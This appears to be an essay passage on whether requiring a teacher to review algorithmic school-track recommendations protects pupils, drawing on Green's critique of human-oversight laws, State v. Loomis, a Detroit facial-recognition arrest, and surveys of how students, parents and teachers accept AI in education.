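Laws often deal with doubts about software by requiring a person to make or review the decision. Green examined 41 policies of this kind, more than half of them laws or bills, and found two flaws. People are poor at catching an algorithm's errors, so the requirement does not protect the people it is meant to. The requirement also makes a bad tool look safe enough to adopt, and shifts the blame from the officials who chose the tool to the employee who used it.

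One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and then it has to be good enough to deserve that influence. Another example is Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

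Schools could easily end up in the same position. The vendor advertises the software as more consistent than teachers. When a capable girl is placed in the wrong track, the vendor and the school board both say her teacher was free to reject the recommendation. Yet many of the possible causes of the misplacement were outside the teacher's control.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
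|---|---|
| The model underrated pupils from schools like hers | The developer |
| The threshold for the higher track was too strict | Whoever set it, such as the school board or the ministry |
| The teacher had two minutes for each pupil | The school's management |
| The teacher knew about an illness and did not mention it | The teacher |

The main argument for keeping the teacher in charge is that a family needs someone accountable to it. A mother can ask a teacher for reasons, show her a letter from the hospital and ask her to think again. In England in 2020, an outstanding student at a weak school had no such person. Green would also keep people involved, but he wants a public body to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. The impact assessment in the EU's AI Act resembles the written justification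 but requires no public vote or approval.

Under such a scheme, the board or ministry would be accountable for the tool and the threshold, and the teacher for what she did with the recommendation. Parts of Green's argument apply less well to schools. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. But if the software and the teacher are each wrong about one child in five, using both can still improve decisions, provided they are wrong about different children. Green also assumes that the algorithm usually predicts better than the person checking it, which no one has shown for school placement.

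### Is early tracking the real problem?

A ten-year-old in Bavaria or a twelve-year-old in the Netherlands needs a forecast only because the school system separates children so early. On this view, separating them that early is a bad decision, and better advice only refines it. Waiting would improve the forecast, as it did in Zurich, and a fifteen-year-old can speak for herself better than a ten-year-old can.

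Good advice might also make early selection harder to criticise. Green similarly fears that good oversight makes a tool harder to oppose even when it is unjust. Röhl and Kirchner draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's claim that schools reward children for sharing the culture of educated families and then call the result talent. They argue that an algorithm hides this behind technical rationality.

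A primary school cannot abolish tracking, and its pupils need a secondary school place by the end of March. Withholding useful advice from them would not bring reform closer. The evidence on strict tracking is also disputed, and it does not settle whether separating children later would help them learn.

The advice could even be to postpone the decision. If a pupil's estimated chances in two tracks are close, the software could display this and recommend a mixed class, where she can stay for another year or two. If a ministry published how many pupils fell into this group, critics of early tracking could use the figure to show how often the country sorts children before anyone can tell where they belong.

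### What pupils, parents and teachers say they accept

Someone may welcome advice from an AI system and still refuse to let it decide. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a two-wave survey that measured these attitudes separately. The survey asked respondents how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system", and also which way of making the decision was best, with options that differed in how much control people keep. Acceptance of AI decisions fell after generative AI became popular, but a respondent who rejected them could still choose AI advice in the second question.

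The largest survey on schools comes from Quebec. Karran, Charland and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-stakeholder Perspective on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Acceptability in Education*, analysed answers from 608 students aged 16 to 18, 381 parents and 203 teachers. Each person read about one of four imaginary systems. One marked exams, and its description, assigned at random, said either that a teacher validated the grades or that no teacher did. Across all four systems, giving the AI more autonomy lowered people's intention to use it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

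Autonomy, privacy, transparency and explanations together accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the differences between people's answers. When the exam system's grades were not validated, students thought them less fair and parents had less confidence in them. Teachers cared more about whether the system explained its marks. The participants came through a tutoring organisation and social media, so they may not represent Quebec's families. A mark on one exam also matters less than a child's school track.

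For *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*, Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima interviewed 16 German pupils aged 12 to 18, using storyboards in which either the pupil or an AI controlled things like homework, group work and data. The pupils were fairly willing to let an AI choose exercises, partly because they expected classmates to pick the easy ones. They wanted teachers to have the final say because a human "knows you better", as one put it. They were most protective of their data, and some said constant monitoring would make them anxious.

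In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), pupils saw teachers as the gatekeepers of the classroom, and teachers wanted to be able to override an AI's assignments. Teachers also feared that pupils would find the AI fairer than their teachers, but pupils said they trusted teachers more. In the focus groups for *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (2025), parents wanted teachers to use AI as a tool without depending on it. One parent said that parents should have most of the say about AI in schools. Dutch parents have less say than that over their child's school advice.

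These questions all concern marking, classroom tasks or AI in general. A school that wants to know whether families would accept placement advice should ask separately about software that shows the teacher an estimate, software that recommends a track the teacher may reject, software whose recommendation stands unless the teacher gives a reason, and software that makes the decision itself. The school should also tell families how often its teachers catch wrong recommendations. Many people in these studies accepted AI on the understanding that a teacher would check it, but the Greek teachers corrected only about half of an error they could see for themselves.
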